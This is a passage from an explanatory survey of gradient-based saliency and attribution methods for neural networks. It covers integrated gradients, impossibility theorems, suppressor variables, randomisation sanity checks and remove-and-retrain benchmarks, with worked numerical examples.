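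Gradient times input does not solve the problem here, because 2 × 0 is still 0. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the method can give important inputs a score of zero for this reason. It uses only the slope at x, which differs from the slope earlier on the path from x′ to x.

*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the slope along the straight line from x′ to x:

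IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With x = 2 and x′ = 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is ½, so the input's score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole output. In general the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. This follows from the chain rule, because the output changes along the line at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

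The score depends on the reference. For the input x = 2, a reference of 1.5 gives a score of 0 because the function is flat between 1.5 and 2. A reference of −1 gives a score of 2. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference for which the network's prediction is near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves uniqueness using other sets of requirements. The choice of requirements is still partly a matter of taste. For example, for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the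 smaller value all along the line from the reference to the input. A method from economics that changes one input at a time and averages over the possible orders assigns ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

### Why one map cannot show both

In general, a map of contributions can't also serve as a map of sensitivities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that, in general, no saliency map of a piecewise linear function can both account for the output and depend only on the linear piece in which the input lies. This is because a linear piece has one weight per input plus a constant, while a map has only one number per input.

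They illustrate this with a function that jumps in places. A continuous version, which a ReLU network can compute, is

f = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1)

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

All three points lie in the same linear piece, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Yet integrated gradients gives x₂ the higher score at one point, x₁ the higher score at another, and both the same score at the point in between. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive, but the scores are misleading only if someone reads them as sensitivities. They are correct as contributions, since raising x₁ from 0 to 1.5 adds 2.5 to this output and raising x₂ by the same amount adds 3.5.

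Their own solution keeps the gradient and adds a score for every bias in the network. For ReLU networks,

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ

In the two-unit network at (1, 1), the input terms add up to 3 but the output is 2. The first unit's bias is −1 and the derivative with respect to it is 1, so including the bias term of −1 brings the total to 2 without a reference. In the saturated example, however, the whole output is attributed to the constant 1 at the front of the formula and the input is still assigned zero, so a user learns nothing more about x.

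These differences disappear for a linear model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for smooth enough models, any method meeting three common requirements, including completeness, equals gradient times input plus a remainder that is zero if the model is linear. Ancona and colleagues asked when the scores for a group of inputs add up to the effect of setting the whole group to zero. They prove that, for gradient times input, integrated gradients and three related methods, this holds for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. One score per input cannot show that two inputs matter only in combination.

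### Logit or probability

The choice between logits and probabilities also affects what a gradient can show. To find the gradient of a softmax probability, start from its logarithm:

log pᵢ = fᵢ − log[exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C)]

The derivative of the last term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. The derivative of log pᵢ is the derivative of pᵢ divided by pᵢ, so

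∇pᵢ = pᵢ [∇fᵢ − Σ_k p_k ∇f_k]

*Grad-CAM++* (2017), which presents a method for drawing maps from a network's internal layers, uses the same formula for derivatives with respect to those layers. As pᵢ approaches 1, the weighted average approaches ∇fᵢ and the bracket shrinks to zero. Suppose three logits have derivatives of 3, 1 and −1 with respect to some input. If the classes are equally likely, the derivative of p₁ is ⅓ × (3 − 1) ≈ 0.67. If the model is nearly certain, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the derivative of p₁ is only 0.98 × (3 − 2.94) ≈ 0.06, even though the logits' derivatives are the same.

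The gradient of the loss shrinks toward zero in the same way, because it is the bracketed expression with its sign reversed. Rescaling the map restores its brightness, but Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) warn that random noise from training can easily dominate gradients this close to zero.

Logit gradients do not fade, but they have the defect described in the first section. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit shifts every logit gradient by ∇g and changes no probability. The probability gradient does not change either. In its formula, the shift adds ∇g to both ∇fᵢ and the weighted average, since the weights add up to 1, and the two cancel. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a standard image classifier. An alteration that left the probabilities unchanged badly distorted the maps based on logits but did not affect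 those based on probabilities.

The choice between logits and probabilities can matter even without tampering. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes inputs that change every logit at the same rate, so they can have large logit derivatives without affecting a class's probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) observes that a logit map for one class may highlight regions that belong to another, and proves that, for one popular method, using probabilities subtracts the other classes' maps. It also notes that researchers still disagree about which output to use.

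Logit gradients usually resemble the object, which is odd if they can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also form a rough model of what each class looks like. One can read exp(fᵢ) as proportional to how common an image is within class i. The gradient of fᵢ then shows how to make the image more typical of class i, rather than how the classifier tells classes apart.

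To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 photographs with an extra term, called score-matching, that pushes this hidden model toward the real distribution of images. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%, but the gradient maps became cleaner. Pushing the hidden model away from the real distribution made the maps noisier. They then used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels, and measured an ordinary network's accuracy on the resulting images. The score-matched network's gradients identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. This result is hard to explain if maps succeed on such a test because they describe the particular network under study.

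Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier. Adding g does not affect the gradient of the difference between two logits, and this gradient need not shrink as the model becomes certain. But the user has to choose a second class to compare, and the map may change with that choice. Whichever output the user chooses, a small, rapidly oscillating term like the sine term above can greatly change its gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret use such a term to show that two models with almost the same loss can have very different loss gradients.

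### Directions missing from the data

Suppose that x₂ is 0 in every example, like a corner pixel that is always black. The models x₁ and x₁ + c·x₂ then make identical predictions on all the data for any c, but their derivatives with respect to x₂ are 0 and c.

As the temperature example showed, this can also happen with inputs that vary. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explain that training determines a classifier only along the directions in which the data vary. They altered the maps of trained classifiers in this way while keeping the predictions.

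Images vary little in most directions of input space. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculate that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance in the MNIST handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 inputs, 98 directions account for the same share.

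One might hope that training leaves the derivatives in the unused directions at zero. Melamed and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If x₂ is always 0, the weights on x₂ never move, and they keep their random starting values. In a network with one hidden layer, d inputs and m hidden units, let ℓ be the number of unused directions and k the number of units that are on. With standard random starting weights and a fixed output layer, the part of the gradient that lies in the unused directions has a length of at least

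√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are on and 90% of the directions are unused, this is about 0.47. When the unused directions greatly outnumber the hidden units, Melamed and colleagues also prove that a change in these directions, often a small one, can flip the predicted class.

Starting from smaller random weights reduces the effect, and so does weight decay, which shrinks even the weights that the data don't affect. Anders and colleagues suggest keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data, which doesn't require a new model. For x₁ + c·x₂, this gives (1, 0) for any c. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) found that the fraction of the gradient this would keep was 0.31 for a standard model and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one. Multiplying the standard model's gradient by the input raised the fraction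 only to 0.40. During training, the gradients quickly aligned with the data, then became less aligned as the network fitted the labels more closely.

We don't know in advance the directions in which real images can vary, so someone has to estimate them with a second model. Sarpong and Commey point out that this model needs checking too. The projection also discards accurate information about the prediction's sensitivity. If a speck of dust makes the black corner pixel light up, the prediction x₁ + c·x₂ changes by c times the pixel's brightness. The discarded information may be the most important part for a user worried about broken sensors or deliberate attacks.

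Projection also does not settle how to rank correlated inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose that two equally good models use the same two inputs, but one relies more on the first and the other more on the second, as networks with different splits between Celsius and Fahrenheit do. A ranking that places one input above the other for both models must be wrong about one of them.

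### Inputs that cancel noise

Suppose one microphone records a voice and the hum of a machine (x₁ = signal + noise), while a second, beside the machine, records only the hum (x₂ = noise). The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the voice perfectly, and its gradient is (1, −1). A map of the gradient's absolute values would show the two microphones as equally important, although x₂ alone contains no information about the voice.

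Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use this model to argue that a gradient shows how a network extracts the signal, not what the signal is. The noise largely determines the weights. If the second microphone recorded the hum at double strength, the best model would become x₁ − ½x₂, even though the voice would still reach only the first microphone. Gradient times input is also affected by the noise. With the original weights, if the voice is 0.5 and the hum is 3, the inputs are 3.5 and 3, and the scores are 3.5 and −3. The scores add up to the correct output, 0.5, but the hum accounts for 3 of the 3.5 and all of the −3.

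Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor* variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out a noisier case in which the label is +1 or −1, x₁ is the label plus noise, and x₂ is separate noise that is correlated with it. If c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two noises, the best possible classifier has weights in the ratio

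w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁/s₂

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the input unrelated to the label gets slightly more weight, in absolute value, than the input that carries all the information.

Wilming and colleagues consider it an error for the gradient to give credit to x₂, because they define an important input as one that has a statistical relationship with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) takes the same view and lists other popular methods that give credit to suppressors. But the model does rely on x₂. Scrambling the second microphone's recordings would replace the right hum with the wrong one, and the squared error would rise from zero to twice the variance of the hum. Wilming and colleagues show that such scrambling tests also give credit to x₂, and they consider this a flaw in the tests. By the definition of reliance used here,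 both the tests and the gradient are correct. If a user unplugged the second microphone because a map left it out, the model's predictions would get worse.

The gradient does not show that x₂ is informative about the label. A doctor who sees a large derivative for a blood measurement might look for its role in the disease, even though the model uses it only to correct another measurement.

The covariance between each input and the model's output is a better tool for that purpose. In the microphone example, it is positive for x₁ and zero for x₂. Kindermans and colleagues based their PatternNet method on this idea, applying it to every unit in a network. In VGG16, a large image classifier, the directions learned this way captured more of the information entering each unit than the weights did, which suggests that cancelling noise is a large part of what such networks do. Covariance has the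 opposite weakness, however, because a third microphone that also recorded the voice would have a positive covariance with the output even if the model ignored it.

### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can tell from an input's score how the model would respond to changing that input. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. A radiologist may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

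Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference from the reference. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on the same idea as Shapley regression values.

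The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously over a range wider than the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that some of the reference values lie in that range but outside the neighbourhood. The second is that the possible models include functions that behave in any given way near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size easily satisfy the second assumption.

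A user might apply a rule to the score to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. The theorem states that, in the worst case, any such rule detects one kind no more often than it wrongly reports it, which is no better than flipping a coin. Three functions of one input, with a reference of 0 and an input of 1, show how this happens.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score from any complete method | Derivative at 1 |
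|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Near x = 1, some of the functions rise, some fall and some stay flat. With only one input, completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for all of them. So a positive score does not mean that raising the input will raise the output.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it, and it gives three different results in this table. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether a model responds to an input, provided the changes are small enough, while complete and linear methods can fail at this. As printed, their result fixes the size of the change before the model is chosen, but the size has to depend on the model, because a function can be flat at x and drop sharply just beyond it. For the same reason,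 the gradient cannot guarantee anything over a neighbourhood of fixed size without extra information, such as the K in Taylor's theorem or the distance to the nearest border.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the methods fail in practice. For the family of simple curves axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that under certain conditions on the reference the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and tested how well each method predicted whether raising an individual input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually responsive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

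The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it seems, because each test changed a single pixel, and people look for regions in these maps. The experiment doesn't show whether the maps would better predict the effect of changing a whole object.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and running the model again. This comes with a guarantee if the output can't change faster than some known rate L. An effect of size ε then spans a stretch of input values at least ε/L long, so random trials will eventually land on it. If L is 1 and the user wants to detect an effect of 0.01 within a range of 0.05, that stretch is at least a fifth of the range, and eleven random trials will find it more than 90% of the time. For ten inputs that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 trials. The trials needed grow exponentially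 with the number of inputs, which rules out this kind of guarantee for all the pixels of a photograph.

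## Tests that randomise the network or remove its inputs

Theorems about small functions don't show how well gradient maps work for the networks people use. Researchers test these maps indirectly, either by randomising the network and checking whether the map changes, or by removing the pixels that the map ranks highest and checking whether accuracy falls. The best-known results seem to conflict. Plain gradients passed the randomisation test but ranked pixels no better than chance in a removal test.

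### Randomising the weights

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no trained network, so it can't explain one, yet its output looks very much like some saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) pointed out this resemblance and proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail.

One test starts with a trained network and its map for an image. The researchers replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again. Then they randomise the next layer down, and so on until no trained weights remain. A map that still looks the same at that point can't depend on what the network learned. They also tried randomising one layer at a time while keeping the trained weights in the others, with similar results.

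The largest network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Smaller networks classified MNIST digits and pictures of clothing. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with several measures. These included the rank correlation between pixel scores, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order, and SSIM, a standard measure of how similar two images look.

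| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes substantially | Pass |
| GradCAM (a coarse map from the last convolutional layer) | Changes substantially | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Fail |
| Guided GradCAM (the product of the two methods above) | Hardly changes | Fail |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Mixed |

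In the mixed cases, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately if the scores kept their signs. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the bird in a photograph was still visible after several stages of randomising. Multiplying by the input causes this similarity, because even random numbers multiplied by a photograph give a noisy copy of it.

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it fitted more than 95% of them. The network memorised its training set and did no better than chance on new images. Its gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still marked most of each digit, so an analyst could easily have accepted them as explanations even though the network had learned nothing general.

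Plain gradients can also pick out edges without any learning. Suppose a filter with random weights −1, 1 and 0.5 slides along a row of pixels, and the network adds up the ReLU outputs. The derivative for each pixel is the sum of the weights that connect it to units that are on. Suppose the pixels have brightness 10, 10, 10, 2, 2 and 2, with more 10s before them and more 2s after. Only the unit centred on the fourth pixel is off, because it receives −10 + 2 + 1 = −7. The derivatives for the six pixels are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which vary only around the edge. Adebayo and colleagues derive the two-dimensional version of this result and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

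### Objections and repairs

An MNIST image is a digit on an empty background, so a correct map would probably mark the digit whether or not the network had been trained. If a map changes little when the network is randomised, that may therefore be because the images are simple, not because the method is faulty. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) makes this objection and tests it on tasks where trained and random networks should respond to different things.

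In one of Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for a trained one. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to identify. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer either.

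They judged the maps by eye, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. Guided backpropagation's maps still don't measure sensitivity accurately, as the small two-unit network showed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. SSIM compares two maps A and B patch by patch, and one of the factors it multiplies together is

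(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, the factor is then only 0.005. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh random dots each time would get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps are speckled, so they have an advantage over smoother maps that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

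Their other objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the output respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit combines two equally large groups of signals with random weights, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as every signal in the other. If the strong group's total is positive, the chance that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most about 3%. In residual networks, randomising a layer also leaves intact the copies of signals that skip over it. After randomisation, the class scores of a 34-layer network stayed clearly correlated with the original ones.

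Binder and colleagues then ranked the methods with a different test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which reverses the order from the randomisation test. They conclude that the randomisation test can only show whether a map depends on the weights at all, and that its scores should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

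Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One, *Smooth MPRT*, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the maps, to remove the advantage that speckled maps have. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps then scored worse, while the score for guided backpropagation barely changed. On one network, the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so speckle explains just a small part of the gap.

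*Efficient MPRT* doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts the pixel scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole network:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The measure is the relative increase in a map's entropy when the network is randomised, so a rise from 4 to 5 gives 0.25. The reasoning is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. Guided backpropagation scored higher than plain gradients on this measure. But a map that is already noisy cannot become much noisier, even if its noise correctly describes the trained network. In some settings the measure also ranked SmoothGrad or GradCAM below purely random scores, though by small margins.

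Hedström and colleagues also checked how consistently each test behaves when they disturb the inputs or the model. In all 16 combinations of task and methods, one of the repaired tests was more reliable than the original, often only slightly. The best scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Every attribution method's output changed to some degree when they randomised the network, so all the methods, including guided backpropagation, pass the simple yes-or-no version of the test. That is the only version that none of these critics reject, and it is easy to pass.

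### Shifting the encoding

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* describes a test with two networks that make identical predictions. One reads pixels coded from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the other reads the same pixels coded from −1 to 0. To build the second network, add a constant m to every input and adjust each bias in the first layer to compensate:

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

The value entering each unit is then w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + b₁, as before, so all later values and the derivatives are also unchanged. On MNIST, both networks were right 98.3% of the time, and their gradient maps were identical.

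Gradient times input gave different maps for the two encodings. If a black background pixel has a derivative of 2, it scores 0 × 2 = 0 in the first encoding and −1 × 2 = −2 in the second. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero also gave different maps, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. A reference defined as the darkest value in the data changes with the encoding, so it gave identical maps for both. But this reference failed when the researchers added a checkerboard to every image instead of a constant, because the squares appeared in the map. They also calculated a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit.

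These differences come from the choice of reference, though the paper treats them as errors because the networks' behaviour doesn't change. If the user shifts the reference together with the data, integrated gradients gives the same map for any shift. The test is therefore a good reason to define the reference by its appearance rather than as a number. The plain gradient passes the test by simple algebra, so passing is no evidence that its ranking is right. It would fail a test that changed the scale of only some inputs, as in the example with metres and centimetres.

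### Changing the image slightly

A map can also change when the network stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 too slightly for a person to notice. The network gave the same label, but the maps were very different. The attack worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method that also uses a reference. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) contrasts this with an ordinary adversarial attack, which pushes an image across the boundary between two classes. An attack on the map moves the image along the boundary, so the label stays the same while the gradient changes direction.

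The gradient can be correct at every point and still change quickly where the output hardly changes. In the earlier function x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), moving x₂ from 0 to 0.0016 reduces the derivative with respect to x₂ from 10 to about 0, while the output rises by only 0.01.

Ghorbani and colleagues deliberately searched for harmful changes, so their result doesn't show how much ordinary camera noise would alter a map. But people often treat a map as the reason for a label, and they can't do that if two photographs that look identical and get the same label have very different maps.

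### Deleting the top-ranked pixels

Deletion tests measure reliance more directly. The researcher ranks the pixels with a map, replaces the top-ranked ones with a neutral value such as the average colour, and runs the network again. Repeating this for more and more pixels gives a deletion curve, which plots the probability of the correct class. The faster that probability falls, the smaller the area under the curve and the better the ranking. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area indicates a better ranking.

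A photograph full of grey dots is unlike anything in the training set, so the network may fail on it whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ImageNet network classified 76.68% of the original test images correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

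They also demonstrate the problem on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carry information about the label. They deleted the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, as if the order were good. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

Hooker and colleagues take this as a clear case for retraining, but the data support another reading. All 16 inputs contain some of the same strong noise, so a model can use the uninformative inputs, like the microphone beside the machine in the previous section, to cancel it. Removing those inputs harms that model, but a new model trained without them can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative inputs with one another. The fall in accuracy without retraining therefore correctly measures the first model's reliance on the removed inputs,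 even though they contain no information about the label.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built a benchmark called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They used a map from the original network to rank the pixels of every training and test image. They then replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measured its test accuracy. They used a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), and repeated the training five times for each setting.

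This table gives the percentage accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels. A good ranking removes the useful pixels, which lowers accuracy.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
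| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The gradient did worse than random choice on all three data sets, including at the lower levels of removal. On Birdsnap, the new network lost only about ten points of accuracy when nine tenths of the pixels were removed in the order given by the gradient.

However, this ranking used signed derivatives, whereas a saliency map normally shows their size. If five pixels have derivatives of 5, 1, 0, −1 and −5, a signed ranking removes the pixel with −5 last, even though the network is as sensitive to it as to the pixel with 5. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which gives the same ranking as the absolute values in an ordinary saliency map, all three basic methods, including the gradient, did only slightly better than random.

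Ordinary SmoothGrad, also ranked by signed values, did even worse than the gradient on Birdsnap. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy was still 65.02%, almost as high as with the full images. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradient from each noisy copy before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies. Both did far better than random. The two measures differ only by the square of the average gradient, so they are nearly equal when that average is small. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, but couldn't explain why.

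Removing whole objects may be an advantage in ROAR for a reason unrelated to the original network. A new network can guess the values of scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but it can't do this for one large patch. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) smoothed the maps from its own method, and the method's ROAR result improved to match those of the best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a similar test that fills in the missing pixels. The outline of the removed area may also reveal the answer, because a grey patch shaped like a bird still looks like a bird.

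### Keeping the top or the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compare both ends of the ranking. They keep only the k% of inputs with the largest derivatives, ignoring signs, set the rest to zero, and train a new network. They do the same with the k% that have the smallest derivatives. The result is the difference in test accuracy:

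DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

If the new networks reach 60% accuracy with the top tenth of the inputs and 70% with the bottom tenth, DiffROAR is −10 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative value means the inputs the network is least sensitive to are more useful for the task than those it is most sensitive to.

The tests covered four image data sets, and the result for each setting is an average over five runs. The networks for SVHN (house numbers) and Fashion MNIST (clothing) were small and fully connected. Those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, were residual networks (ResNets). Each architecture had a standard version and adversarially trained versions.

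| Data set | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Positive | Positive and considerably higher |
| Fashion MNIST | Near zero at most levels | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | Negative when k is below 40% | Mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 | Negative when k is below 40% | Mostly positive |

Shah and colleagues ranked inputs by the size of their gradients, so the signs can't explain the negative results. The results also held when they changed the architecture or training settings of the new networks. Without retraining, the results were broadly similar but less consistent across architectures.

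This seems to contradict the ROAR result, in which squared gradients did slightly better than random on the full ImageNet. Both findings could hold, because randomly scattered pixels give a new network a rough view of the whole picture, while pixels from either end of a ranking may bunch together and give a poorer view. Shah and colleagues offer another explanation, that gradients mark places where the object appears in other images. They tested it on BlockMNIST, a data set they designed for the purpose.

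### Why adversarial training gives clearer gradients

On all four data sets, DiffROAR rose with the strength of the attacks used in training. Shah and colleagues cite several proposed explanations, including that adversarial training suppresses irrelevant features and that it tilts the gradient towards the directions in which real images vary.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) develop the second idea in *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They call a network "off-manifold robust" if its output changes less when an image moves in a direction in which real images don't vary than in one in which they do. They prove that the gradient of such a network lies approximately along the directions in which real images vary, so it looks like part of a picture rather than speckle. The best possible classifier is also off-manifold robust.

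The model x₁ + c·x₂ from the previous section, where x₂ is always 0 in the data, shows how training can produce this pattern. Standard training leaves c at its starting value. An attacker who can change x₂ by 0.1 can move the output by 0.1 times c, so adversarial training pushes c towards zero. It can't remove the dependence on x₁ without losing accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained with noise or with a penalty on the gradient, both of which researchers had used in the 1990s to improve generalisation. If a network is made too robust, however, it also stops responding to real differences, and both its accuracy and its gradients get worse.

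A clear map from an adversarially trained model describes only that model. If a hospital uses a standard network, training a robust one and reading its map won't reveal what the standard network relies on. For the map to apply, the hospital would have to switch to the robust network, which may be less accurate on ordinary images.

### Why the tests disagree

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value, and a network computes f = x₁. The network ignores x₂, so a faithful ranking puts x₁ first, as the gradient (1, 0) does.

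| Test | What happens | Apparent quality of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | The gradient changes | Passes |
| Replace x₁ with its average in the same network | The output no longer varies | Good |
| Replace x₁ with its average and retrain | The new network uses x₂ and is just as accurate | Worthless |

A map that showed the smallest derivatives as the brightest pixels would also pass the randomisation test, because it would change whenever the weights did, even though its ranking would be backwards. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, as it must to explain them, but doesn't show that its ranking is correct.

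Retraining measures how much information about the label remains in the data for a new network to find, so it doesn't directly show which pixels the original network relied on. Fisher and colleagues' objection to comparing two models applies here too. Photographs are so redundant that a new network can be nearly as accurate without many of the pixels the original relied on. Gradients can therefore pass the randomisation test and do badly in ROAR without contradiction.

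Redundancy alone doesn't explain the results for standard networks, though. It would push DiffROAR towards zero, but the two standard ResNets scored below zero, and adversarially trained models scored above zero on the same test. The inputs with the largest derivatives in those standard ResNets were therefore poor guides to where the useful information was. One can test whether they were also poor guides to what the ResNets relied on by deleting inputs without retraining, but the result depends on what replaces the deleted inputs.

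### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on that choice of filling. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) uses examples and theory to argue that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on it. For example, painting pixels black removes a white cat from a photograph but leaves a black cat unchanged, so a map that correctly marks the black cat gets no credit. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore calculates the usual area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, and also measures how its results change when the pixels are altered in different ways.

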